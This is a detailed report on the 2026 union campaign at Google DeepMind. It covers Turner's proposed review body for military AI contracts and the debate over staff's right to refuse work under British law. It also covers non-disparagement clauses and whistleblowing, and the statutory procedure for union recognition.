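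Turner wrote the proposal for Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and took vacation days to do it. Over lunch in California on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean head the review body. Dean did not take up the idea.

On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who asked two senior policy staff at DeepMind to evaluate it. One of them referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. Turner pressed for a quicker decision and offered to fly to London to answer questions, but got no reply. Google signed the Pentagon agreement on 27 April.

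This is Turner's account, and the policy staff have not given theirs. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication. A month is also not long for a large company to assess 25 pages of new rules for its government business. But if Google had wanted the proposal to inform its Pentagon negotiations, it would have had reason to move faster. It could also have adopted part of the proposal, such as the yearly report, without settling the rest.

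### The framework and the union's demands

Turner's standards would permit much of what the CWU wants to end. The US and Israeli militaries could keep using Gemini, and could even use it to help choose targets, as long as a person made a real decision about each attack and Google could monitor the system. The campaign's unqualified ban on "AI weapons or surveillance tools" would rule this out.

The framework would still cover some of the work that staff object to most. It applies to armies and police forces outside the United States and requires a review of existing contracts. The body could have asked whether someone working with the Israeli military wanted Gemini to recognise soldiers in drone footage in order to attack them. However, the framework excludes ordinary storage and computing power, so it would not cover much of Project Nimbus.

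The body is less independent than the one the CWU seems to want. The text would allow all seven members to be Google employees, and one executive would appoint them all. The public would not see their reports. A company lawyer would attend every discussion, partly so that Google could claim legal privilege and keep the records out of court. That claim might fail, because American courts do not protect every conversation that a lawyer attends, but the intention is clearly to let Google control what outsiders learn.

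Turner accepted these limits to make the plan easier for executives to approve. The unions do not have to accept them. They could adopt Turner's rules on access, deadlines and reporting, and ask for members from outside Google.

### Hassabis's objection and Turner's reply

Hassabis once wanted more formal protection than Turner proposed. He told Sebastian Mallaby, author of the biography *The Infinity Machine*, that DeepMind's founders had tried to negotiate a structure that would keep AI safe without anyone having to trust Google. He came to think this was unrealistic. He said a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He also doubted written charters, because people who draw firm lines years in advance will probably put them in the wrong places. He decided he could achieve more by earning the trust of Google's leaders and being present when they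 made decisions.

Turner agrees that a board might fail under pressure, but replies that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure and has worse incentives. Executives own shares in the company, are friends with their colleagues, and may see themselves as loyal to it. They also work in private, so outsiders can't tell whether they objected. Turner adds that Hassabis's presence did not produce any binding limits in the Pentagon agreement.

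That last argument is strong but not decisive, since Hassabis may have prevented something worse. The point about privacy is better, because outsiders cannot tell whether an executive fought hard and lost or said nothing. They therefore have little basis for the trust that Hassabis's approach requires.

Hassabis does not oppose outside oversight in general. Zhao reports in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务* that in July Hassabis proposed a US-led body through which the AI industry would regulate itself, modeled on FINRA, which supervises American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel its members, so a similar AI regulator could be much harder for Google to ignore than an internal board. But a US-led regulator might be reluctant to restrict what the Pentagon buys.

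### Which features answer the objection

Google's record points to a more common problem with boards than the one Hassabis criticises: Google could easily stop them from operating. The 2014 board apparently met once and the 2019 council never met, so neither was tested in a crisis. The health panel did criticise DeepMind, and ended after a reorganisation.

Turner's protections against this are the best part of the design. Google could still change or abolish the body, cut its budget, or move relevant AI work out of its reach, but only after giving AI staff 30 days' notice. If it abolished the body, it would also have to disclose any unresolved findings.

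If the chief scientist leaves, the framework also passes the power to appoint members to the head of the review body. This would already have happened if Google had adopted the framework in April, because Dean left in August to start a company. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up running DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. If Google adopted the framework now, the appointments would presumably fall to Hassabis, who doubts that such boards work.

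The yearly report partly answers the objection. The body would count overrides whether or not executives liked it, so the report would not depend on their courage. A researcher told Fortune in early May that many employees still did not know about the Pentagon agreement. Under Turner's rules, they would eventually have learned that leaders had overridden a finding. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said employees' leverage had always come from "pointing out the problem" and making controversial projects too costly to continue. The report would help them do that, but it could appear months after the company signed a contract, and it would give numbers without naming the contract. A notice to staff within a week of each override would be more useful.

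The body is weakest where members would have to stand up to management. The chief scientist could remove a member by giving a written explanation. A contract would also go ahead if the body missed its deadline, so nervous members could let it through by doing nothing. Turner could fix this by requiring the company to wait for a signed finding.

Cloud's two seats do little harm in ordinary votes, because the other five members can outvote them. They matter more when the body wants to take a dispute to Alphabet's board of directors. That takes five votes for a finding about the use of force but six for one about profiling, so the two Cloud members could together block an appeal about profiling. If both had to withdraw because their teams had negotiated the contract, only five members would remain and such an appeal would be impossible. Turner included the appeal to the board partly as something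 to give up in negotiations, but the unions should want to keep it and lower the threshold.

The framework probably would not have stopped the April agreement. Even with the full extension, the review would have ended in late May, well before the Pentagon's deadline of 8 July for contractors to accept any lawful use. Google's leaders could then have overridden the finding, but they would have had to defend the decision in writing to seven colleagues, and employees working on the deployment could have refused to continue.

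A veto would be a more direct answer, but it would give Google's leaders a stronger motive to appoint members who would never use it. It would therefore be worth little unless the unions also won control over some of the appointments. If the unions can win only one, members whom Google did not choose and cannot dismiss would probably be more valuable than a veto, because they could at least tell staff when the company ignored them.

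## The right to refuse work and to speak about it

The campaign wants individual employees to be free to decline projects on moral grounds, because even a good ethics body would sometimes approve work that some of them consider wrong. UTAW's list of demands also includes stronger protection for whistleblowers. British law already protects moral beliefs and some reports of wrongdoing, but it seldom lets an employee refuse a lawful task. Such a right would be hard to define at DeepMind, where much of the technical work goes into a model that Google sells to all its customers, including armies.

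### What the campaign has asked for

Alliance News reported that the CWU wants an "individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds". These grounds are not limited to war or surveillance, so an employee could also refuse work for an oil company or an abortion clinic. Gizmodo summarises UTAW's version as letting staff abstain from work that violates their ethical or moral beliefs. That could mean a single task within an otherwise acceptable project.

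By December the organisers seemed to want a narrower right. They told Steinhorn that they wanted it written into a collective agreement, and that it mattered most for technology that lets militaries automate killing without restraint.

Nobody has published the details that would determine how well the right protected employees. Few would use it if Google could pass them over for promotion after they refused work, or dismiss them because it had no other work for them. The unions would also have to settle who decides whether an objection is sincere and how much notice an employee must give before leaving a project.

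### Moral beliefs in British employment law

An employee in Britain normally has to obey an employer's lawful and reasonable instructions, but doesn't have to commit a crime. Under the International Criminal Court Act 2001, it is a crime to help someone commit genocide or war crimes. But an engineer would find it very hard to prove that a particular improvement to Gemini had helped someone commit these crimes, especially when even Google may be unable to see how an army uses the model.

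For lawful work, the most relevant protection is in the Equality Act 2010, which forbids employers to discriminate because of a religious or philosophical belief. The test for a philosophical belief comes from *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, a property company's head of sustainability, argued that the company had made him redundant because of his beliefs about climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that such beliefs could qualify, and set five conditions:

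1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is a belief, and not just an opinion based on the information currently available.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, is compatible with human dignity and does not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

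A pacifist would probably meet all five conditions, as would someone who believes that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. The second is harder to meet with a more specific objection. For example, the view that Google should not supply the Pentagon under its present leadership looks like an opinion about current events, which a change of defense secretary might alter. An employee with that view would do better to rely on the general principle behind it.

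Even a protected belief does not automatically entitle an employee to refuse work. An employer may not dismiss people simply for being pacifists. But it may apply a general rule that disadvantages pacifists, such as requiring everyone on a team to work on all the team's contracts, if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in the London borough of Islington, refused to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples because of her Christian beliefs. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2009 that the council could require her to conduct them, and she lost again at the European Court of Human Rights in 2013.

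An engineer at DeepMind might do better than Ladele. Her refusal conflicted with the council's policy of treating gay residents equally, while an engineer who declined a Pentagon project would not be denying a service to any group that equality law protects. Google also has plenty of other work to offer. Still, the engineer would learn whether the law protected the refusal only after refusing the work, perhaps losing the job, and bringing a claim. Tribunals can order an employer to take someone back after an unfair dismissal, but they rarely do, so the usual remedy is money.

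A contractual right would fill this gap. It could require Google to offer other work at the same pay, and employees could know in advance whether it covered them. It could also protect objections that fail the *Grainger* test, such as a considered judgment that one contract is wrong. Turner's framework contains a much weaker version, since it lets staff refuse a deployment only after executives have overridden the review body. Employees who thought the review body had made a mistake would have no right to refuse under it.

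### Doogan and the meaning of "participate"

Parliament has created a similar right to refuse to take part in abortions. Under section 4 of the Abortion Act 1967, nobody has a duty to "participate in any treatment authorised by this Act" to which they have a conscientious objection, except to save the patient's life or prevent grave permanent injury.

In *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014), the Supreme Court considered how far that right extends. Mary Doogan and Concepta Wood were Catholic midwives who coordinated the labour ward of a Glasgow hospital. Their employer expected them to assign, supervise and support the staff who carried out abortions, though not to carry them out themselves. Scotland's highest civil court had agreed with the midwives that the right covered this work.

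The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, held that participating in treatment means taking part in a "hands-on" capacity. The treatment begins with the drugs that induce labour and normally ends with delivery. It includes the connected nursing care but not the managerial work around it. Lady Hale reasoned that Parliament could hardly have meant to cover the managers who decide to offer abortions, the caterers who feed the patients or the cleaners who keep the ward hygienic, although they all help make the treatment possible.

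The ruling interprets a statute about medicine and would not bind a tribunal reading a contract about software. But it is the best British guide to how judges might treat a conscience clause that does not define its main verb. Applying it to three imaginary Google employees shows what the unions would need to specify.

#### The engineer who tunes a model for a military client

This engineer adapts Gemini for an army, for example to help its analysts recognise vehicles more reliably in aerial video. The engineer works directly on the tool and knows who the customer is, so this is the easiest case for a right to refuse.

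The reasoning in *Doogan* could still leave engineers unprotected. The protected activity in that case was the treatment itself, and the nearest military equivalent is arguably the attack. On that comparison, only the soldiers participate, and an engineer is more like a manufacturer of surgical instruments. The contract could avoid this problem by defining the protected activity as developing or adapting AI for a military customer.

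#### The researcher who trains the base model

Under *Doogan*, a researcher who trains the base model (the general system that Google later adapts for particular purposes) would almost certainly have no right to refuse the work. The midwives in that case at least dealt with the care of particular patients, whereas the researcher may not know that a military customer exists.

Yet the researcher may contribute more than the engineer to what the army can do, because most of the model's abilities come from base training and tuning usually adds only a little to them. The DeepMind employee raised this difficulty in ZNetwork, saying that engineers can build a model for war without intending to. *Doogan* makes the right to refuse depend on how close people are to the final act, but someone far from the act can still be important to it.

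The CWU's word "contribute" might help the researcher, because in ordinary English it covers indirect help that "participate" does not. But the work has no separate civilian part, so to respect the refusal Google would have to find the researcher a job unrelated to Gemini or train a separate model for armies. If many researchers refused at once, the effect would be close to that of the research strikes Nolan described.

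#### The technician who maintains the servers

*Doogan* clearly excludes the technician, whose role resembles that of the hospital's cleaners. This seems right for an ordinary data centre, where the same machines might serve both military and civilian users. It is less convincing if the technician looks after servers that Google has installed solely for a classified military network, because the whole job is then to support the military, even though the technician never touches the model.

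A better test than "participate" or "contribute" might be whether the task would exist without the customer or use the employee objects to. This would protect the engineer and the technician on the dedicated military servers, but not the researcher or a technician in a shared data centre, because Google would need their work anyway.

Google could weaken such a clause by describing military work as a general improvement. If an army asked for better recognition of soldiers from the air, Google could assign the task as part of making Gemini better at video for everyone. Employees would therefore need a right to ask which customer had prompted a task. Without it, they could refuse only the work they happened to learn was military, though such a right would be awkward for classified projects.

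### The case against a broad right to refuse

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues on legal grounds that staff may not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. An employer could also make a good practical case against the demand.

Few people may understand a given part of a frontier model, so one refusal could delay a whole project. A customer that relies on the system for defence would not want its maintenance to depend on whether the current team objects to the work. Refused work would fall to colleagues, including some who also dislike it but feel less strongly. A right without limits would also protect refusals based on beliefs that most of the campaign's supporters reject. For example, an engineer could refuse to correct a model's bias against gay users, or to help a hospital that offers abortions.

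DeepMind's staff are also well paid and in demand, so an employer could reasonably suggest that anyone who finds its business immoral should work elsewhere. Staff who object would then have to give up their jobs to keep a clear conscience.

The last argument doesn't fully account for how much someone can lose by resigning, for instance if their visa depends on the job. It also leaves out Google's own interests. Steinhorn reports that attrition is a major concern for DeepMind and that replacements are hard to train because the technology changes so quickly. Moving an objector to another team is probably cheaper than replacing them. Microsoft said in 2018, when it defended its work for the US military, that it would support employees who wanted to move to different projects. This policy gave nobody an enforceable right, but it suggests that a large technology company can accommodate objectors.

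The unions could meet most of the other objections by asking for less. They could limit the right to weapons and surveillance, require notice and a handover, and exclude refusals that would discriminate against customers. They could also make an exception for urgent defensive work, such as stopping a cyberattack on a hospital, modelled on the Abortion Act's exception for emergencies.

The objection about the base model is much harder to meet. A right broad enough to cover everyone who improves Gemini would let researchers refuse the main part of their job and still be paid. Google would be justified in refusing such a right. Restrictions on customers would better address these researchers' objection.

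Even a narrow right has a drawback for the campaign. If everyone with strong objections leaves the military projects, the people who remain will be less likely to notice or report abuses.

### Sofia Liguori's resignation

A right to refuse projects would have done little for Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind on 20 October 2026, because she had no military project to refuse. Since joining in May 2023, she had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, in a team that looks for beneficial uses of the technology. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she described herself as part of the company's "ethics washing", because projects like hers made Google look good while it sold AI to armies.

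Liguori told Breese that she knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined. She learned about its role in Gaza while on maternity leave. After returning in August 2025, she wrote to her team to ask how it could do "AI for good" without discussing the contract. A senior manager turned down her request to raise it at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

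The Pentagon agreement in April finally led Liguori to stop working. She combined sick leave with holiday, and formally resigned about six months later. Steinhorn reports that Liguori was particularly concerned about the lack of human oversight when AI helps to select and attack targets within seconds. Liguori told Ette Media that the greatest danger was AI working exactly as its makers intended, and that companies were giving up both restrictions on their technology and the ability to monitor it. The known terms of the Pentagon agreement support her complaint about monitoring.

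Her objections went well beyond particular contracts. In her resignation letter, which Biddle quoted, she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in present-day society "will definitely be a net evil". She told Ette Media that no good technology could come from inside companies like Google. Meeting any of the campaign's demands probably would not have kept someone with these views at DeepMind. But she had tried for months to start a discussion inside the company, and she risked a lawsuit by taking the matter to the press.

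### The lifelong clause and the law on whistleblowing

Liguori's contract forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. Unlike an ordinary duty of confidentiality, an employee can breach this kind of non-disparagement clause by criticising the company over facts that are already public. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had looked into the other frontier labs and found none with a clause as restrictive. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign something similar, but stopped in 2024 after journalists exposed the practice.

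The Employment Rights Act 1996 limits what these clauses can do. It protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to health or safety, and attempts to conceal any of them. The wrongdoing can happen abroad, and the worker can be mistaken as long as the belief was reasonable. Section 43J makes any agreement void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

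Whether a disclosure is protected depends partly on whom the worker tells. Disclosures to the employer qualify most easily, and those to an official regulator responsible for the matter also qualify fairly easily. Britain has no obvious regulator for the military use of commercial AI, so an engineer with concerns about it might turn to a journalist. The engineer would then have to believe that the information was substantially true, act reasonably, and not be acting for personal gain. Usually the engineer must also have raised the matter internally first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The rules are looser for exceptionally serious wrongdoing, which would surely include complicity in genocide. The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, so it gives little protection to someone who reveals official secrets.

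These rules would cover an engineer who had evidence that Google was knowingly helping an army commit war crimes, but not one who thought Google's lawful contracts were immoral, and the Pentagon agreement allows only lawful uses. Most of Liguori's resignation letter is opinion about AI's effects on society, which section 43J does not protect. She came closer to a protected disclosure when she told Ette Media that Google had been warned, internally and by consultants, that Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations.

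Google might have struggled to enforce the clause even against pure opinion. To win more than nominal damages, it would have had to show that the criticism cost it money, and English courts are reluctant to order people not to speak about matters of public interest. But few engineers would want to test this against a company worth trillions of dollars. One DeepMind employee, quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, concluded that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

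### An engineer's claim against Google

One former DeepMind engineer is testing the existing protections in an employment tribunal. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal* describes flyers he distributed in the London offices. They read "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide" and "Is your paycheck worth this?" He also emailed staff about the abandoned pledge on weapons and surveillance and urged them to join a union.

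The engineer is suing for unfair dismissal, discrimination because of his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes, and mistreatment as a whistleblower, according to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026). Foxglove, a campaign group that supports his case, says Google dismissed him in October 2025. Google disputes his account and had concluded that he resigned, which he denies. The tribunal may therefore have to decide whether Google dismissed him.

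If there was, his belief will probably pass the *Grainger* test, and the argument will be about the flyers. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may not dismiss people merely for expressing a protected belief, but may dismiss them for expressing it in an objectionable way if dismissal is proportionate. Asking colleagues whether their pay is worth it may irritate them, but it is mild for a political leaflet.

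The whistleblowing claim looks more difficult. The engineer says he was alerting colleagues and managers to Google's failure to meet a legal obligation to prevent genocide. The Genocide Convention places that obligation on states, so Google will presumably argue that it had no such duty. On that point the engineer needs only to show that his belief was reasonable, but he must also have disclosed information and not just made accusations. The flyers are a further problem because they were for his colleagues, and telling colleagues may not count as telling the employer.

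Even if the engineer succeeded completely, the campaign's demands would remain largely unmet. He could win compensation and make Google more careful about disciplining people who protest, but he would not establish a right to refuse military work.

### The staff protest and Google's concessions

After Liguori spoke to the BBC in October, other DeepMind employees in London checked their contracts and found the same clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post reported the protest on 3 November. A Google spokesperson responded that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

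Google made different concessions to different groups:

- **Former employees.** An executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This protects Liguori.
- **New employees.** Google changed the contract it offers them. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that they will no longer face restrictions after they leave.
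- **Current employees.** Their contracts had not changed by 5 November. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that Google was looking to amend them retroactively.

The assurance to former employees has some legal force. If they criticised Google because they relied on a clear promise not to sue, a court would probably not let the company sue them. But Google could withdraw the promise for the future, and a new chief executive might not feel bound by it. Staff want the wording removed because executives' assurances leave them unsure what they may say, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

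Google made this concession within about two weeks of Liguori's resignation, without recognising a union. The petitions that staff signed in 2025 and 2026 about its military work had won nothing comparable. This is surely partly because the clause was embarrassing and Google lost almost nothing by giving it up, whereas the contracts bring in money and government goodwill.

These changes still fall short of the stronger whistleblower protection UTAW wants. They mainly concern what people may say after they leave, but colleagues who stay know more about current projects. Deleting the clause would not free current employees to criticise Google in public either, because they owe it a general duty of loyalty and it could still discipline them under its own policies.

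The unions could ask for a positive right to speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a workable version in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks from the technology, and to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets. The letter was about AI risks in general, so the unions would need to extend the right to the ethics of who buys the technology.

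## Recognition: from Google's refusal to the request for a ballot

Google softened its non-disparagement clause without bargaining, and it could reverse most of that change the same way. The unions want Google to be required to negotiate, so they need recognition, which Google refused in May 2026. By early December, DeepMind's London staff expected a vote on recognition but had not yet held one. A change in the law in April has made such a vote much easier for the unions to win.

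### A first for a frontier AI lab

The CWU called its talks with DeepMind "an historic first". No other Western frontier lab is known to have had a recognised union by December 2026. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic are coming to support organising, partly because they worry about the concentration of power in the company. Steinhorn also mentions growing interest at Meta and Microsoft. But in the United States, only 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs are unionised, compared with 10% of other workers.

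The word "Western" is necessary in the claim because large Chinese companies, some of which build leading AI models, commonly have a branch of the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party controls. France also complicates the claim because national agreements there cover most employees, even those whose employer has never dealt with a union. Staff at the Paris lab Mistral may therefore already have collectively agreed terms. The CWU and Unite want an independent union to bargain with the lab itself, which is quite different from both arrangements.

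The closest comparison is the Alphabet Workers Union, which has no recognition for Alphabet's own staff but does have some members with bargaining rights. The first were shop workers for Google Fiber, Google's internet service, in Kansas City. They voted 9 to 1 for the union in March 2022, Fortune (2022) reported, but their legal employer was a contractor, BDS Connected Solutions. Workers on the Google Help team won the union's first contract in December 2024, according to CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. (The CWA is the American union to which the Alphabet Workers Union belongs, and is separate from the British CWU.)

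The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) announced that in April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, ruled that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain over workers employed by the contractor Accenture. Google and the union then filed competing petitions in different appeals courts. The choice of court may decide whether Google counts as a joint employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026). But the ruling concerns a contractor's writers and analysts, not the researchers who build Gemini, so DeepMind would still be first even if Google lost.

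Google's American employees have to rely on public pressure. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported that more than 100 of them rallied outside the company's headquarters in July while union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections. Google has no legal duty to discuss a petition, but it would have to negotiate with a recognised union in Britain about some things.

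### The refusal and the talks at Acas

DeepMind's leaders refused recognition on 19 May and offered to meet the unions through Acas. A spokesperson told AFP, in a report carried by Alliance News, that this was "a standard next step".

Google also gained time by offering to negotiate. The offer gave the two sides another 20 working days, which they could agree to extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). Assuming Google received the letter on 5 May, this second period ran until 17 June. If Google had simply said no, the unions could have gone to the CAC four weeks earlier.

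The unions had little choice but to accept, because a union that rejects an employer's proposal to involve Acas, or does not reply within ten working days, cannot take its request to the CAC. The CWU welcomed the offer at once and predicted a formal ballot of staff "in the coming months".

Neither side has said much in public about how the talks went. On 12 November UTAW announced that a ballot would be facilitated, and on 1 December Steinhorn wrote that the vote would come soon but gave no date. By then, nearly seven months after the letter, the unions apparently still had no recognition.

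A better documented dispute may help explain why recognition takes so long. UTAW also represents British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, who are formally employed by a company called Safeguard. According to the timeline in Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the union asked for recognition on 24 June and met Safeguard, with an Acas mediator, on 31 July. It applied to the CAC on 6 August while the talks continued. Safeguard wanted to exclude managers, lawyers and human resources staff from the bargaining unit, and the CAC expected to settle that question by 20 November. This is the union's account, and Safeguard blamed the union for ending the talks. But the timeline shows that a union can apply during talks, and that the two sides can spend months arguing just about who is in the unit.

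### What the unions have filed

Unions apply to the CAC for recognition, not for a ballot, and the CAC orders one if needed. An announcement that staff will vote is therefore not evidence that the unions have applied, or that the CAC has accepted an application or scheduled anything.

The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) publicly lists every application it registers. Its *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists a joint application by Unite and the CWU for Google UK Limited, but the entry dates from 21 November 2025, more than five months before the letter about DeepMind, and showed no decision as of April 2026. The application probably comes from an older campaign for recognition across Google's British workforce. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* attributes that campaign to the mass layoffs of 2023 and complaints about pay, appraisals and disciplinary procedures, and does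 not mention military work.

No application to the CAC based on the May letter is publicly known, so Google and the unions could be arranging the coming vote themselves, perhaps with help from Acas. This seems the more likely explanation if the vote really is imminent, because the CAC usually takes months to get from an application to a ballot.

In a private ballot, Google and the unions choose the electorate, the question and the winning margin, and Google recognises the unions because it has agreed to. In a CAC ballot, the law settles most of these terms, and Google has to accept the result. Losing a CAC ballot would also bar the unions from applying again for three years.

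### The statutory procedure

The CAC's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the procedure for applications received from 30 October 2026.

#### Application and acceptance

The unions send their application to the CAC and copy it to Google. Google then has five working days to respond and to give the CAC a list of everyone who was in the proposed bargaining unit on the day the application arrived. The CAC uses this list to measure union membership and, later, to decide who can vote. New recruits don't count, so Google could not change the result by hiring more people afterwards.

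A panel of three has ten working days to decide whether to accept the application. The main test is whether at least 10% of the unit, or 120 of 1,200 people, belong to the unions. The unions would pass if half of the about 300 employees who reportedly wanted to join the CWU in April 2025 are now members. If Google disputed the number, a CAC official would compare the unions' membership list with the company's staff list, without giving either side the names.

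Before 6 April 2026, the unions would also have had to satisfy the panel that a majority of the unit would probably favour recognition, according to *Trade union law changes from April 2026*, a guide by the law firm Penningtons. Unions often used petitions to show this, and the older Google campaign asked staff to sign one. The Employment Rights Act 2025 abolished the requirement from that date. The government can also cut the membership test to as little as 2%, or 24 people in this case, according to *Trade union rights*, by the law firm Thompsons. It had not done so by the end of October.

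Once the CAC accepts an application, the unions cannot apply again for substantially the same unit for three years, even if they withdraw the application. This gives them a good reason to recruit more members before they apply.

#### The bargaining unit

If Google and the unions disagree about who belongs in the unit, they have 20 working days to settle it. After that, the panel has ten more to decide. It must first consider whether the unions' proposed unit is appropriate, and may substitute a different one only if it is not. The panel gives most weight to whether the unit is compatible with effective management. It also looks at where people work and tries to avoid small, fragmented units.

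This stage could be dangerous for the unions because Google might argue that DeepMind is too closely integrated with the rest of the company to bargain separately, and that the proper unit is all 7,000 or more of Google's British staff. The unions would then need at least 700 members to continue, and most of the voters would work outside DeepMind. Google has given no sign yet that it intends to argue this.

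The unions would have a reasonable chance of keeping their proposed bargaining unit. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Annual Report 2025-26* records 76 applications for recognition that year. In most cases the parties agreed on the unit themselves. Panels decided it in 13 cases and approved the union's proposal in nine.

#### The ballot

If more than half of the workers in the bargaining unit are union members, the CAC normally declares the unions recognised without a ballot. At DeepMind that would take 601 members. The CAC can still order a vote if it thinks one would be good for industrial relations, or if it has reason to believe that many members do not want the unions to bargain for them.

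Otherwise there is a secret ballot. The unions have ten working days to call it off, after which the CAC appoints an independent body to run it within 20 working days. The vote can take place at work, by post or both, and the employer and the unions split the cost.

The fixed time limits from application to ballot add up to 70 working days, or about 14 weeks, but the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) can extend most of them. The CWU's attempt to win recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge took far longer. According to the CAC's *Recognition Decision* (2026), the union applied on 15 May 2025 and voting closed on 18 March 2026. The two sides had disagreed about the bargaining unit and the union's access to staff. The CWU then accused Apple of unfair practices during the ballot. The panel rejected the accusation, and the final declaration came on 1 June.

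The CWU lost that ballot by 71 votes to 17, with all 88 eligible workers voting. Under the old rules, the panel could accept the application only if it believed a majority would probably support recognition. DeepMind's researchers are in a very different position from shop staff, but the result suggests that early enthusiasm may not last until the vote.

Some of the newer rules would help the unions in a similar dispute. Unions can now ask for access to staff as soon as the CAC accepts the application, instead of waiting for the ballot. The ban on unfair practices, such as threatening workers or offering them money to vote a certain way, also starts at that point. A union that complains of an unfair practice no longer has to show that the practice changed, or was likely to change, how anyone voted.

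#### The declaration

If the unions win, the CAC declares them recognised. They and Google then have 30 working days to agree on how to conduct negotiations. If they fail, even with the CAC's help, the CAC can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce. The procedure requires Google to negotiate, but not to agree to anything.

### The end of the 40% rule

To win the ballot, the unions need only more "yes" votes than "no" votes, and there is no minimum turnout. The official notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms that this majority rule covers applications made since 6 April 2026. Under the previous rule, the "yes" votes also had to equal at least 40% of the bargaining unit, including people who did not vote.

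Suppose that in a unit of 1,200 people, 400 vote yes and 300 vote no. The unions have 57% of the votes cast, but only a third of the unit has voted for them. They win under the present rule, but would have fallen 80 votes short under the old one, which required 480 "yes" votes. The table shows the outcome for other vote counts.

| Yes | No | Share of the unit voting yes | Old rule | Present rule |
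|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 33% | Lost | Won |
| 301 | 299 | 25% | Lost | Won |
| 480 | 120 | 40% | Won | Won |
| 500 | 550 | 42% | Lost | Lost |

At a turnout of 50%, which the organisers hope to exceed, the new rule requires just over 50% of voters to say yes, whereas the old one would have required 80%.

The old rule had a reasonable purpose, since it may seem wrong for a quarter of the staff to impose a union on the rest. But it in effect counted everyone who didn't vote as a "no", including people who were ill or didn't mind either way. It also gave employers who opposed a union a reason to discourage voting. Under the present rule, opponents have to vote, as they do in most elections. Still, a narrow win on a low turnout would give the unions little authority in a dispute with Google, so they have good reason to aim for much more than the legal minimum.

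### Prospect's access agreement

On 2 November Google agreed to let Prospect, another British union, recruit in its UK offices, including King's Cross. Prospect can talk to staff in person and online, and hold sessions about joining a union. Prospect signed a similar agreement with Meta in September, covering about 5,000 people, Stan reports.

Prospect can speak to Google's staff, but without recognition it cannot bargain for them. It hopes to sign up enough members to seek recognition later.

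The agreement is also weak evidence that Google has become friendlier to unions. Since 30 October unions have had a legal right of access to workplaces, and an employer that keeps refusing can be fined up to £500,000. If the two sides cannot agree on terms, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) can set them, according to its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). Google would therefore have had trouble refusing for long. Its spokesperson said that it had made the agreement "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). Prospect's general secretary, Mike Clancy, presented the agreement as proof that unions can reach agreements with the biggest technology companies, and both descriptions may be fair.

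Prospect's arrival could make it harder for the CWU and Unite to win recognition. If Google voluntarily recognised Prospect for a group that included even one person in the DeepMind unit, the CAC would normally have to reject a later application from the other two unions. It would also have to reject both sides' applications if they covered overlapping units and each had 10% membership. Neither has happened, and British unions have their own procedures for settling such disputes. But Google could use a recognition agreement with Prospect to avoid bargaining with unions that are campaigning about weapons.

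### Two accounts of Google's conduct

Google has said little in public. It says that it values constructive dialogue with employees and that the Prospect agreement preserves the "respectful, direct dialogue our culture is built on". Employers often use "direct" to mean dialogue without a union in between.

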